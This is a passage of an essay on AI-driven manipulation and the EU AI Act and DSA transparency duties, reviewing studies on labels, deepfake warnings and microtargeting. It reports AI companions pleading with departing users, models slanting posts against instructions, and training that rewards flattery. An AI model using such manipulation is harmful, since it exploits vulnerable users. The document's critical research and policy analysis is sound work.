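The widely quoted average of 37% excludes Flourish, and including it lowers the average to 31%. De Freitas and colleagues take Flourish as a sign that design intent matters. Flourish does show that a companion app can let users leave without pressing them to stay, but it differs from the other apps in purpose, business model and probably software, so it cannot show why they behave differently. Character.ai also hosts characters that its users create, so in some cases another user may have written the character that pressed someone to stay.

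In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) asked nine language models to draft or polish social media posts on contested topics while preserving the author's meaning. The models still slanted the posts, for example in favour of gun control and against atheism. Since this went against the instructions, the slant was presumably learned in training rather than designed. Flattery may also come from training. *Beyond Accuracy* (Li, Yi and Chen, 2025) describes how training on human ratings can unintentionally reward answers that please and mislead.

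Tsirtsis and colleagues then examined X's "Explain this post" feature, whose instructions the company had published. On abortion, the feature supplied supporting context more often for pro-life posts than for pro-choice ones, and the researchers traced this to a single written guideline. Publishing the instructions allowed outsiders to find the cause, but not to determine whether the guideline's writer wanted that result or failed to foresee it.

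Even when no person planned the manipulation, one can look for intent in the system's behaviour. Franklin, Moreira Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, adopt a definition on which a system aims at an outcome if it could have acted otherwise, can recognise the outcome, predicts that its action will bring the outcome about, and benefits from it. The adversary in the game with the squares roughly meets these conditions, and one can say so without believing that software wants anything. On this definition, one can test for intent by examining logs and reward functions. Disclosure would also involve an extra step, because a company whose system has learned a tactic must discover the tactic before it can disclose it, whereas a tobacco company already knows its own purpose.

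### Is choosing the reward a form of intent?

Some would attribute the intent to whoever chose the system's reward. Cohen leans this way and writes that the consequences of manipulation by AI depend on the system's "human-defined objective". Developers also know the risk. *RLNVR* (2025), which describes a method for training models on real-world reactions, warns that a model trained only on engagement may learn to produce clickbait, and recommends adding measures of quality and human review. A company that has read such warnings and still rewards only the time users spend cannot claim to be surprised by the result.

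This is right about responsibility but stretches the word "intent". A restaurant owner might pay waiters a bonus for each bottle of wine they sell. The owner wants to sell wine, as every diner knows, but does not necessarily want the waiters to keep filling the glass of a customer who is trying to stop drinking. If the owner learns that they do this and keeps the bonus because sales are good, not having wanted it is no longer an excuse.

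A company intends to manipulate people only if it aims to steer them and means to do so by hidden means. Choosing a reward for a system establishes the aim, but it establishes intent to use hidden means only if the person choosing can foresee those means fairly specifically. Keeping a feature after its effects have become clear comes much closer to manipulative intent, because the company has then accepted the means as well as the result. Klenk's account, which treats manipulation as careless influence, would count the company as manipulative even before those effects were clear, because a reward for time spent doesn't depend on whether a stimulus gives anyone a reason to stay. Legal tests of intent may use a different threshold.

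If intent can arise after launch, the evidence for it lies mostly in dated internal records:

- Prompts and guidelines, with their authors and revisions, would show that a person asked for a stimulus.
- The definition of the reward would show what the company was pursuing and whether it set anything against engagement, such as a penalty for keeping people who had said goodbye.
- Tests of the same model before and after training, like those El and Zou ran, would show that training introduced the tactic.
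- Results of live experiments, broken down by type of user, would show what the company could have known about the people most affected.
- Minutes or messages about the decision to keep the feature would show whether anyone had read those results, and what they made of them.

None of this would fit on a label or be much use to the 19-year-old, but an investigator could use it to establish when the company began to tolerate a learned effect. A company can avoid producing the most damaging records, however, by looking only at averages, which would hide harm to 2% of its users. An investigator would also want to know which breakdowns of the data the company's staff proposed and who rejected them.

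## What do the transparency duties in the two acts make visible?

The AI Act and the DSA contain about a dozen transparency duties. Some only put a short notice in front of the user, while others could give an investigator the internal records that show when a company began to tolerate a manipulative stimulus. A disclosure about a stimulus can reveal up to four things:

- its *origin*, meaning who or what produced it
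- its *aim*, meaning what the people behind it want, such as a sale or a longer visit
- its *selection logic*, meaning why this person receives it at this moment
- its *effect*, meaning how people's choices differ from what they would have been without it.

For the timed advert, the selection logic matters most. On Susser and colleagues' account, a duty to disclose who sent the advert, but not why it arrived at that moment, leaves the manipulation in place.

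### Notices that a machine is talking

Article 50(1) of the AI Act requires providers to design any AI system that interacts directly with people so that those people learn by the start of the interaction that they are dealing with an AI. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) are the most detailed guide to Article 50. They are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

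Interaction here means a two-way exchange. The European Commission says the duty covers chatbots, voice assistants, companions, bots on social networks and AI agents, which carry out tasks such as making bookings or negotiating. Agents must also disclose whom they are acting for. The duty does not cover recommender systems because, in the Commission's view, they do not normally interact directly with users. The social network therefore does not have to give users an AI notice for the feed, even though software picks every post.

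Providers can omit the notice in two cases. The first is when the artificial nature of the exchange is obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person. This person is the "average consumer" of consumer law, whom Cohen thought a poor guide to what individuals need. The European Commission interprets this exception narrowly. A provider cannot rely on it if the general public can use the system, including children or people who know little about AI and would find its nature less obvious. It still covers systems such as a coding assistant available only to professional developers. The second exception covers systems that the law authorises to detect, prevent, investigate or prosecute crime, but not those the public uses to report crimes.

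One prominent notice that the user is dealing with an AI is usually enough, but companion chatbots will probably need more. The European Commission expects periodic reminders where users may be in distress, become emotionally attached or develop addiction-like behaviour, and it names AI companions as an example. A system must also disclose that it is an AI when someone asks or seems likely to be confused, and calling it an "assistant" is too vague.

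All these reminders repeat the same fact, that the messages come from an AI. A companion app could open with "I am an AI", repeat it every hour and still answer a farewell with "You're leaving already?" without breaching Article 50(1). The provider would not have to disclose that the reply keeps people in the app, or how often it does so. The reply might still be illegal for other reasons, since complying with a transparency duty does not make a system lawful.

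For some stimuli, though, the manipulator needs to hide the origin. If a bot on a social network poses as a worried neighbour to win votes, much of its influence depends on readers believing it is a person. Disclosing that it is an AI and whom it is acting for would remove that deception. The companion's users, by contrast, already know or can easily learn that they are talking to software.

### Marks that software can read

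Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers of systems that generate or alter images, video, audio or text to mark the output in a machine-readable way and make sure that people can detect the mark. A provider might use a watermark, which is a pattern hidden in the content, or metadata, which is information attached to the file. The solution must be effective, interoperable with other providers' tools, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible.

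The grace period for systems already on the market ended on 2 December 2026, and nobody has to mark output from before August.

Providers need not mark standard editing, such as corrected grammar, or changes that leave the substance of the input alone. There is again an exception for law enforcement. The European Commission also excludes several kinds of output that matter for the test cases:

- Playlists and feeds that only select or rank existing content need no mark.
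- Source code needs none either, and this includes the markup languages in which developers write web pages.
- Very short outputs, such as single words and the labels on an interface, are exempt too.

If the airline used AI to rebuild its seat page for each visitor, putting the free option where that visitor was least likely to look, the code and the button labels would both be exempt. The companion's three-word plea might also be exempt, because the guidelines do not specify how short an output must be to qualify.

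A user benefits from a mark only if they check for it. For this duty, the European Commission treats "first exposure" as the moment when someone who wants to verify a piece of content opens a detection tool. The 19-year-old who scrolls past the supplement advert never opens one. Researchers, authorities and platforms can make better use of the marks, since their software could check millions of items. A researcher could measure, for example, what share of weight-loss adverts contain AI-generated images. This depends on platforms preserving the marks, which the Commission encourages but the AI Act does not require.

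Even an expert can learn from the mark only that a machine made or altered the content, not who created it. The European Commission advises against processing information about the creator when marking content. Providers may record a fuller history of the content but do not have to.

The Commission published a voluntary code of practice on 10 June 2026 that sets out practical steps for marking and labelling. Independent experts drew up the code, according to Munch's *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). The law firm Jones Day predicts in *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice on Marking and Labelling* (2026) that the code will become an important reference point for showing compliance.

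Companies have an incentive to sign such a code because of how authorities will supervise them. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Commission assesses whether following a code is enough to meet the marking and labelling duties, and can adopt common rules if it is not. If the Commission finds a code adequate, authorities will mainly check whether signatories follow it. Other companies must demonstrate compliance in their own way and can expect more requests for information. None of this applies to the notices that chatbot users must receive, because the code covers only AI-generated content.

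### Systems that read emotions

Article 50(3) looks like the duty closest to the insecurity advert. It requires deployers of emotion recognition systems to tell the people exposed to them that the system is operating. The same applies to biometric categorisation systems, which sort people into groups, by age for instance, using features such as their faces. The deployer of a computer game that films players to capture their emotions could meet the duty with a pop-up before the game starts. The law-enforcement exception applies here too.

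The AI Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from *biometric* data. A platform that infers insecurity from searches, pauses and late scrolling normally falls outside this definition, although it may reach the same conclusion about a person as a biometric system would. The transparency duty for emotion recognition therefore depends on the kind of data a company uses, not on how sensitive the inference is or what the company does with it.

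Suppose the social network did read faces through phone cameras. It would have to tell users, but the European Commission notes that the AI Act does not require deployers to say why they use such a system. Data protection law may require more. Under Article 50(3) alone, the 19-year-old would learn that the app reads facial expressions, but not that an unhappy expression triggers adverts for supplements.

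### Labels on deepfakes and on some text

Article 50(4) requires deployers to label deepfakes in a way that people can see or hear without special tools. The AI Act defines deepfakes as AI-generated or manipulated images, audio or video that resemble existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. The European Commission interprets "existing" broadly, to include invented people who could plausibly exist. Its examples include a realistic synthetic influencer trying out a sponsored product, and a product image that makes the goods look better than they are. The supplement advert would need a label if it showed an invented customer who had lost weight.

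Content can be a deepfake even if nobody intended to deceive. This makes the duty easier to enforce, and a company cannot avoid it by arguing that its software came up with the image. But it also weakens Cohen's third premise, that labels on deepfakes will often reveal an attempt to influence. One of the Commission's examples of a deepfake is a video in which a synthetic version of a chief executive congratulates employees on their work. That video and the invented slimmer could carry identical labels, so viewers would learn that a machine made the content but not why somebody wanted it.

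The duty to label text is narrower. It applies to AI-generated text that a deployer publishes to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the substance and somebody holds editorial responsibility. Advertising copy is generally exempt, but not, according to the European Commission, if it contains claims about matters such as health, consumer safety or sustainability. AI-written text about the health benefits of the supplement might therefore need a label. The advertiser could avoid the label by having a competent person check the facts and by taking responsibility for publication, and accurate copy that played on insecurity would pass that check.

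The AI Act's duty to label deepfakes does not cover everyone who handles them. Private individuals who post deepfakes for purely personal reasons are exempt. A platform that merely distributes other people's deepfakes is not a deployer, so it does not have to add a label. If a company commissions an advert and leaves the use of AI to the agency, the duty falls on the agency. Works that are obviously artistic, satirical or fictional need only a disclosure that does not spoil them, and there is an exception for law enforcement.

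Article 50(5) requires all this information to be clear and distinguishable, to meet accessibility rules and to reach people no later than their first interaction or exposure. The European Commission does not accept information that people can easily overlook in normal use, such as information that appears only in a manual, deep in a menu or in terms of use.

### Instructions that the public never sees

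Article 13 of the AI Act also requires providers of high-risk AI systems to give deployers instructions that cover, among other things, the system's purpose, its accuracy and the known risks of using it. These instructions could reveal more about effects than any of the labels, since a deployer might learn under what conditions a system harms people.

The duty has not started to apply, because the July 2026 amendments postponed it. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), the later date of August 2028 applies only to AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules. Emotion recognition systems count as high-risk wherever the AI Act doesn't ban them, so a platform that inferred emotions from faces would eventually get instructions from its supplier. As described, none of the four test cases involves a high-risk system.

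### What platforms tell their users

The DSA's duties cover who pays for content and how platforms choose it, whether or not AI produced it. Under Article 26, online platforms must let each user identify the following about each advert as it appears: that it is an advert, on whose behalf the platform shows it, who paid for it if that was someone else, and the main parameters that determined who would see it. If users can change those parameters, the platform must also explain how. Micro and small enterprises are exempt unless they run a very large platform.

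Naming the sponsor gives a fair idea of the aim. This helps in Cohen's tobacco example, because platforms must let users declare that a post is commercial and must show that declaration to others. But the influencer has to make the declaration, and a tobacco company that wants to hide its role will look for influencers who won't make it.

The selection logic is harder to pin down. Cohen expected the value of the duty to depend on the word "meaningful", and the Council of the EU's text of the DSA as adopted still requires "meaningful information" about the main parameters. The recitals add that platforms should explain whether they used profiling and, if so, the main criteria. Consider three explanations that might accompany the supplement advert:

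- "The advertiser wanted to reach people aged 18 to 24 who are interested in fitness."
- "Our system predicted that you might respond to this advert."
- "You often watch dieting videos late in the evening."

All three explanations could be true, but only the last helps explain the timing. The platform may not know that it is true, since its model may have learned the pattern without anyone noticing. Article 26 of the Digital Services Act adds to the problem because it requires platforms to disclose how they determined the recipient but does not mention the moment. A regulator could reasonably argue that an inferred mood is a main parameter whenever it determines who sees the advert, but would first have to discover that the platform used it.

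Article 27 requires platforms to set out the main parameters of their recommender systems, including the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. The social network might have to state that it ranks posts mainly by how long it expects users to watch them. This would be useful because it comes close to revealing the reward that the system is optimized for. But the explanation describes the system in general and is the same for everyone, so a user could not learn from it why a particular dieting video appeared at midnight.

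The DSA requires platforms to put this explanation of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions. Yet the Commission does not accept an AI notice that appears only there, because people often don't read terms of use. Platforms that offer several ways of ordering the feed must at least let users switch between them where they see the feed.

Article 38 requires very large platforms to offer such a choice by giving each of their recommender systems at least one option that does not use profiling. Choosing that option changes the stimulus itself, and someone who switches back and forth can see roughly what profiling adds. But a feed without profiling may still be endless and may still favour whatever keeps the average user watching. Users also have to find the option, and in 2025 a Dutch court ordered Meta to make the choice more accessible and lasting.

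### What platforms must show to experts

Cohen worried that tailored stimuli escape public scrutiny. Articles 39, 40 and 42 of the Digital Services Act partly address this worry by giving outsiders a view across many users, but they apply only to very large platforms and search engines.

Article 39 requires a public archive of adverts that anyone can search by several criteria at once or query automatically. Each advert stays in the archive while it runs and for a year after it last appears. Its entry shows the content, the sponsor, the payer, when it ran and how many people it reached. The entry also shows whether the advert was meant for particular groups and, if so, the main parameters used to include or exclude them. The archive must also include posts that influencers have declared as commercial.

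A journalist could use it to find every version of the supplement advert and see that the seller had aimed one at young women and another at new mothers. This is a real advance on a label that one person sees for a few seconds. However, the archive has gaps just where the timed advert is most troubling:

- It records which groups an advert was *intended* for. If the seller asked for all adults and the platform's model picked out the insecure ones, the entry may only mention adults.
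- It gives the period in which the advert ran but need not give the hours at which people saw it.
- It counts the people reached but does not record how they responded.
- If a platform removes an advert as allegedly illegal or against its rules, the archive must leave out the content, the sponsor and the payer, and give information about the removal instead. The most suspicious adverts may therefore be the hardest to study.

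Yi and Li's contrast between intent and stimuli fits the archive quite well, though not in the way they meant. The archive keeps the advert's text and pictures, along with the seller's declared intentions. It does not keep the exact time the advert was shown, so researchers cannot use it to link the advert to someone's bad evening.

Article 40 goes further by letting the Commission and the Digital Services Coordinator in the country where the company is established demand the data they need to check compliance with the DSA. They can also require very large platforms to explain the design, logic, functioning and testing of their algorithmic systems, including recommender systems. Testing matters because companies learn the effects of their designs from experiments on users. A regulator who asks how a company tested its feed could find out what the company knew about users who were struggling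 to stop.

Independent researchers can also obtain data if a coordinator approves them. In the Council of the EU's text, they must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and be able to keep the data secure. They must also show that they need the data to study systemic risks in the EU or the measures against them, and promise to publish the results free of charge. The coordinator then sends a request to the platform, which has 15 days to ask for changes. The platform can ask for changes only if it does not have the data, or if access would seriously endanger the security of its service or confidential information such as trade secrets. It must propose an alternative, and the coordinator decides.

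A separate route gives researchers, including those at non-profit organisations, access to data that is already public on the platform. They do not need to be affiliated with a research institution, but most of the other conditions still apply.

Among the risks to children's rights, the Council of the EU's text lists interfaces that "intentionally or unintentionally" exploit the weaknesses and inexperience of minors, or that may cause addictive behaviour. Researchers can therefore legitimately study learned stimuli without alleging that a platform planned to manipulate anyone.

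Article 42 of the Digital Services Act requires very large services to publish their risk assessments, the measures they took in response, the report of the yearly independent audit and their response to the auditors' recommendations. The auditors are entitled to access all relevant data and premises, and must give an opinion that is positive, positive with comments or negative. The companies pay for the audits, but the auditors' fees cannot depend on the result.

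A platform may cut confidential material from the reports it publishes, as long as it sends the authorities the full reports and its reasons for the cuts. The public might therefore learn that a company identified compulsive late-night use as a risk without seeing the results that led to that finding. Companies also write their own risk assessments, so what the public learns depends partly on which questions they chose to ask.

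All these provisions depend on how well platforms comply. In December 2025 the Commission fined X partly over defects in its advert archive and obstacles to researchers' access to public data.

### What records of many users can show

Access to data is the best reply to Cohen's argument because it doesn't require the target of a stimulus to notice or resist it. Even if Cohen's fifth premise is true and most individuals cannot resist, a researcher with records of a million users might find the pattern, and a regulator might stop it.

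An invented example shows how this could work. Suppose a researcher obtains delivery records for the supplement advert. When people use the network after ten in the evening and have just watched several dieting videos, the advert appears in 6% of their sessions. In the same people's other sessions, it appears in 2%. The advert is therefore three times as likely to appear in the late sessions:

P(advert | late session after dieting videos) ÷ P(advert | other session) = 0.06 ÷ 0.02 = 3.

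The researcher would need to check whether all kinds of adverts appear more often at night. If they don't, the ratio shows a selection logic that the company may never have written down. No label could show this, because each user sees only whether the advert appeared this time.

The effect is harder to establish. People who have just watched dieting videos may be more likely to buy supplements anyway, so a higher sales rate in those sessions would prove little. A good test would withhold the advert at random from some of these sessions and compare purchases. Article 40 gives researchers access to data but doesn't let them run experiments on a platform's users. They would have to rely on tests the company had already run, or on accidents such as a technical fault that stopped the adverts for an evening.

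Averages can also hide harm to a small group, as in Williams and colleagues' simulation. If the timing of an advert raised purchases by ten percentage points among 2% of users and had no effect on the others, the average would rise by only 0.2 points (0.02 × 10). A researcher would need results for the vulnerable group alone. But the researcher must show in the application that the data are necessary for the research, and so has to suspect which group matters before seeing the data. If the platform has never recorded who seems insecure, it can answer that it does not have the data.

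Published instructions are easier to study than learned behaviour. Tsirtsis and colleagues could trace a slant on X to one written guideline, but a feed that has learned to show dieting videos at night has no written instruction to do so. Researchers must infer how the feed behaves from records of what it did, and it may have changed by the time they publish.

Regulators are better placed than researchers because they can ask for an explanation as well as data. Their position improved in July 2026, when the European Parliament and Council gave the AI Office sole responsibility for supervising, under the AI Act, the providers of AI systems that form part of a very large platform or search engine. The AI Office belongs to the Commission, which can now examine both the feed and the chatbot built into it.

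These powers do not cover every company whose systems manipulate people. The airline is not an online platform, because it sells its own seats on its own website. A companion app that only generates replies to its users isn't one either, although an app like Character.ai, which lets users publish characters for others, might be. Articles 38 to 42 would still apply to such an app only if it reached the threshold for very large services and the Commission designated it. Article 50 of the AI Act gives researchers no equivalent right to see a chatbot's conversations or test results. Without the company's cooperation, they have to test the chatbot from outside, as De Freitas and colleagues did.

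An authority that enforces the AI Act can still investigate a companion app, and anyone may complain to the authority. But a complaint about a breach of Article 50 concerns whether the app disclosed that it was an AI, and the apps that send pleading messages to users who try to leave may well have disclosed that.

### The four test cases

The table assumes that the social network is a very large platform, that the companion app and the airline's website are not platforms, and that every company complies. "Experts" means regulators, auditors and researchers, who do not all get the same access.

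| Stimulus and audience | Duties that apply | Origin | Aim | Selection logic | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timed advert: user | DSA 26; AI Act 50(4) for deepfakes and some health claims | Sponsor and payer; AI origin if 50(4) applies | Yes, to sell | Main parameters, but perhaps not the mood or the hour | No |
| Timed advert: experts | DSA 39, 40 and 42; AI Act 50(2) if AI made the content | Yes | Yes | Intended groups in the archive; actual delivery on request | On request, if the platform measured it |
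| Airline seat page: user | None | No | No | No | No |
| Airline seat page: experts | None | No | No | No | No |
| Feed tuned for time spent: user | DSA 27 and 38 | Yes, the platform's recommender system | Partly, if expected time spent is a main criterion | In general terms only | No |
| Feed tuned for time spent: experts | DSA 40 and 42 | Yes | Yes, from the system's design | On request | On request, if the platform measured it |
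| Pleading chatbot: user | AI Act 50(1) and, if the reply is long enough, 50(2) | Yes, an AI | No | No | No |
| Pleading chatbot: experts | AI Act 50(2), with the same limit | Yes, an AI | No | No | No |

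## Does being told about an influence weaken it?

Experiments can test Cohen's fifth premise, that most people give in to a tailored influence even when they know about it. Psychologists and economists have run dozens of relevant experiments, but few used the stimuli that worried Cohen most.

A complete test needs three groups. One group meets no stimulus, another meets the stimulus without a disclosure, and the last meets the stimulus with a disclosure. If the groups' average outcomes are *a*, *b* and *c*, the disclosure removes this share of the influence:

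(*b* − *c*) ÷ (*b* − *a*)

A share of 1 means the disclosure cancelled the influence, 0 means it changed nothing, and a negative share means it strengthened the influence. Many experiments lack the group that gets no stimulus, so they can show that a disclosure changed people's choices but not how much of the influence remained.

The content of the disclosure matters too. De Ridder, Kroese and van Gestel (2021), in *Nudgeability*, sort disclosures about nudges by whether they reveal that the nudge is there, who is behind it, what it is for or how it works. A nudge usually treats everyone alike, so their scheme has no place for targeting. Adverts and chatbots need a slightly different list:

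| What the disclosure reveals | How it might read on the supplement advert |
|---|---|
| Origin | "Made with AI" |
| Targeting | "This advert was chosen for you" |
| Aim | "This advert is meant to make you buy a supplement" |
| Technique | "We show this late in the evening because people buy more when they are tired" |

The duties in the AI Act and the DSA mostly concern origin and targeting. The candid label imagined earlier, which mentions the reader's insecurity, would disclose the targeting and part of the technique.

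### AI labels on written arguments

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,601 Americans each read a message supporting one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The language model GPT-4o wrote all the messages. The researchers told one group that the author was an expert AI model, told another that it was a human policy expert, and told a third nothing about the author. Participants rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading.

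The messages shifted support by 9.74 points on average. People who saw the AI label moved 0.11 points more than people who saw no label, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.73 to 1.96. The label therefore probably removed no more than about 18% of the influence (1.73 ÷ 9.74). It also made no significant difference to how accurate people found the message or whether they would share it. Inattention cannot explain these results, because 94.6% of the people who saw the AI label believed it.

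However, the label called the AI an expert, which no law requires and which may have reassured readers. Among older participants, the message was about three points less persuasive with the AI label than with the human one. Gallegos and colleagues chose policies on which few people hold firm views, and had the model argue from evidence and expert endorsement. They suspect that such arguments persuade people regardless of who wrote them, and that a label might weaken a personal story more.

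That suspicion seems right. If a message gives a good reason to let colleges pay athletes, the reason is just as good when software wrote it. A reader who ignores the label may be acting sensibly, so the experiment is poor evidence that people cannot resist manipulation. It is better evidence that labeling a message's origin doesn't weaken an influence that never depended on who wrote it. The companion's "You're leaving already?" may be another such influence.

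### Warnings on deepfakes

A faked confession is different, because a confession is evidence of guilt only if the person really made it. Clark and Lewandowsky's *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (2026) reports three experiments with 175, 275 and 223 participants. In two, Americans watched a video in which a fictional local official seemed to admit taking a bribe. In the other, Britons watched a vegan influencer seem to confess to eating meat. Some participants first read a warning that the video was a deepfake and that deepfakes show people doing or saying things they never did or said.

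The second experiment had all three groups that a complete test needs. Participants rated Carter's guilt from −3 ("definitely not") to 3 ("definitely yes"):

- People who watched a version with the incriminating words drowned out gave an average of −0.29.
- People who watched the deepfake without a warning gave 2.14.
- People who watched it after the specific warning gave 0.62.

The warning removed about 63% of the video's influence (1.52 ÷ 2.43), a large effect, although each group had only 34 to 48 people. In the experiment with the vegan influencer, the share of people who judged her guilty because of the video fell from 87.5% to 56%.

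The influence that remained is harder to explain. Among participants in the first experiment who read the warning and said they believed the video was fake, 54% still relied on it to conclude that Carter was guilty. In the experiment with the influencer, the figure was 50%. This roughly fits Cohen's prediction that most people who know the relevant fact will not act on it, though here the share was about half.

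Clark and Lewandowsky concede that the set-up may have confused people. Participants had to judge a fictional man from a video that was fake within the fiction, and some may have answered as if they were following the plot of a film. They also had little other information about him.

Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, found the same pattern in two larger experiments, each with 1,250 people in Britain. Participants read about a hit-and-run accident, and most then watched a deepfake video in which a witness accused a politician. A warning that the video had been flagged as a deepfake, and that its content was therefore likely to be false, lowered ratings of the politician's guilt, but they stayed well above those of people who had seen no video. In the second experiment, the researchers also told some participants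 that the witness was a publicity seeker with fraud convictions. Together, this description and the warning only halved the effect the video had when the witness was described as a respected doctor and there was no warning.

Spearing and colleagues offer an explanation from research on corrections. A correction removes part of a story and may leave a gap, in this case the identity of the driver. People dislike the gap and fill it with whatever information they have, even an accusation they know to be unreliable. If this is right, a warning should work better when it also supplies the true story.

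*An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream* (2025), a study of homemade political deepfakes, gives some support to the idea that disclosure weakens an influence. The fake videos planted false memories of invented scandals in some of the 443 participants and in some cases cut reported voting intentions by up to 20%. After the researchers debriefed participants, a follow-up with 300 participants found no lasting change in beliefs or memories. A debriefing by the people who made the fake is about as complete as disclosure can be, so an ordinary fact-check may do less. *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) reports on a study in which fact-checks failed to undo all the damage to politicians.

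The warnings in these experiments also went further than the AI Act requires, because they told viewers that the events might never have happened. A label under the Act need only disclose that the content is artificial. If the supplement advert showed an invented customer who had lost weight, even that label might make the picture less convincing as testimony. The experiments tested judgements about a bribe or a car crash, so they don't show whether a label would also weaken the wish to look like the customer.

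### Warnings that an advert is tailored

Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, come closest to testing the label "This is an advert chosen for you." They ran three studies, with 666, 432 and 669 participants, using political adverts that had run on Facebook in Britain. A language model scored each advert's text for its appeal to people high or low in openness to experience, a personality trait. The researchers recruited people who scored high or low on it.

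Each person saw ten adverts that matched their personality and five that did not. A popup covered five of the matching adverts until the person closed it. In the later studies, the popup's text warned that the advert appeared to be "written in a style tailored to appeal to you" and that this was probably psychological microtargeting. Participants rated persuasiveness on a five-point scale, answering questions such as whether they liked the advert and would click on it.

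| Study | Advantage of matching adverts | Reduction with the popup | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.215 points | 0.026 points | 12% |
| 2a | 0.149 points | 0.033 points | 22% |
| 2b | 0.171 points | 0.063 points | 37% |

Only the reduction in Study 2b was statistically significant, and barely so. Carrella and colleagues conclude that the popup's effect was practically zero in all three studies, but this claim is too strong. Their test treated any change smaller than 0.126 points as negligible, while the whole advantage of targeting was only 0.15 to 0.22 points. A popup that removed more than half of that advantage could therefore have counted as having no practical effect. The title of their article is more accurate, since the warnings clearly failed to *eliminate* the advantage, but the studies were not precise enough to show how much the warnings reduced it.

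Small differences can matter when millions of people see an advert. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, an earlier study that used the same kind of rating scale, estimated that matching the style of a political message to personality would win over about 2,490 more people in every 100,000. A warning that removed between 12% and 37% of that gain would stop roughly 300 to 920 of them from being won over. This is only a rough guide to scale, because the calculation mixes two sets of experiments and takes ratings at face value. Tailoring may also add less than this. According to *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts found that messages tailored with up to nine personal attributes worked no better on average than a well-written generic one.

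The popup may have done so little for several reasons. Some participants may have read it as a recommendation, since an advert that suits your personality sounds worth reading. They also knew that the researchers had measured their personality through questionnaires they had filled in themselves, which is less troubling than a platform inferring it without their knowledge.

Evidence from commercial adverts suggests that this second reason matters. Kim, Barasz and John (2019) found that adverts worked less well once people learned that the targeting relied on practices they considered unacceptable, such as using information from outside the platform or inferring facts that users had never supplied (cited in Lorenz-Spreen, Geers and colleagues, 2021, *Boosting people's ability to detect microtargeted advertising*). This is the best reason to expect the candid label ("you seem to be feeling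 insecure") to have a different effect from the short one ("chosen for you"), which is almost a compliment. The candid label reveals an inference that many people would resent.

If so, much depends on how platforms word their explanations under the DSA. Even an accurate explanation that mentions age and an interest in fitness would probably leave the supplement advert as persuasive as before.

### Training people to spot the targeting

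Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues tried to improve people's ability to recognise targeted adverts. In their first experiment, 284 British women aged 18 to 40 looked at ten beauty adverts, half written for extraverts ("Love the spotlight") and half for introverts, and said whether each was aimed at their personality. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Women who had first filled in an unrelated questionnaire got 64% right, while those who had filled in a short questionnaire on extraversion and seen their score got 90%.

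A second experiment, with 544 women, tested the parts of the training separately. Women who completed the extraversion questionnaire without seeing a score still answered 83% correctly. Those who only read a description of extraversion answered 72% correctly, hardly better than the 70% among women who read about something irrelevant. People needed to think about themselves before the information helped them. Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues conclude that describing a practice to users may not help them recognise it, which is awkward for transparency policy.

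The improvement is impressive, but the experiments measured detection of targeted adverts, not persuasion. The women also knew they were looking for targeted adverts, and the training covered the one trait the adverts used. A platform's model may use hundreds of signals, and people can't fill in a questionnaire for each. To help the 19-year-old, training would have to make her notice that she feels worst about her body late in the evening, and remember it at the time.

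Recognising an influence may not be enough to resist it. Participants in a study by De Freitas and colleagues resented manipulative farewells but kept chatting. Yi and Li cite a 2021 study by Bongard-Blanchy and colleagues on how users see dark patterns, whose title includes the words "I am definitely manipulated, even when I am aware of it".

But people who expect to give way to an influence may not do so, because people are poor judges of how an influence will affect them. De Ridder and colleagues describe an experiment in which people who imagined a nudge thought it would harm their autonomy, while people who experienced the same nudge reported no such harm.

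### Defaults with an explanation attached

The main evidence about the effects of disclosing an aim or a technique comes from experiments on nudges. Most of these experiments use defaults, options that apply unless people change them, such as the airline's preselected seat. *When and why defaults influence decisions*, a meta-analysis of 58 studies with 73,675 participants, found that defaults have a large average effect of 0.68 standard deviations.

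Typical disclosures say that the preselected amount is meant to encourage donations to a climate fund, which reveals the aim, or that people often stick with whatever option is preselected, which reveals the technique. In 2009, the philosopher Luc Bovens suggested that nudges "work best in the dark". If that were true, such disclosures should make nudges less effective.

On the whole, telling people about an influence does not weaken it. Bruns, Fillon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing transparent and covert nudges*, combined 117 results from 23 publications. They found that disclosing a nudge in a message, if anything, made people more likely to go along with it, with a medium-sized effect. Disclosure had no overall effect on perceptions, such as how much people felt the nudge restricted their freedom. In one example of the positive effect on compliance, Paunov, Vogel and colleagues (2022)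 found in *Transparent by choice* that volunteering a disclosure increased compliance with digital defaults.

This looks like strong support for the view that a disclosed stimulus keeps working, but there are four reasons for caution.

Few of the studies included people who faced no nudge, so most cannot show whether the default kept its power or the disclosure message added its own influence. When Bruns and colleagues analysed only the studies that did include such a group, the positive effect was no longer significant. A message such as "We have preselected this to protect the climate" is also a request to keep the default. *Transparency and nudging* (Michaelsen, 2024) calls the combination of default and message a "double nudge" and describes an experiment by Paunov and colleagues in which the message alone influenced people slightly more than the default did.

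Many participants did not understand the disclosures they read. Michaelsen reports that in several studies only about half, or fewer, could answer simple multiple-choice questions about the disclosure. In two experiments by van Rookhuijzen and colleagues, about a third of people noticed unaided that an option was preselected, and under 60% noticed even when a message pointed it out. Because so many people missed or misunderstood the disclosures, these results can hardly show what informed people would do, but they do show what a legal notice might achieve in practice, which is more useful to lawmakers.

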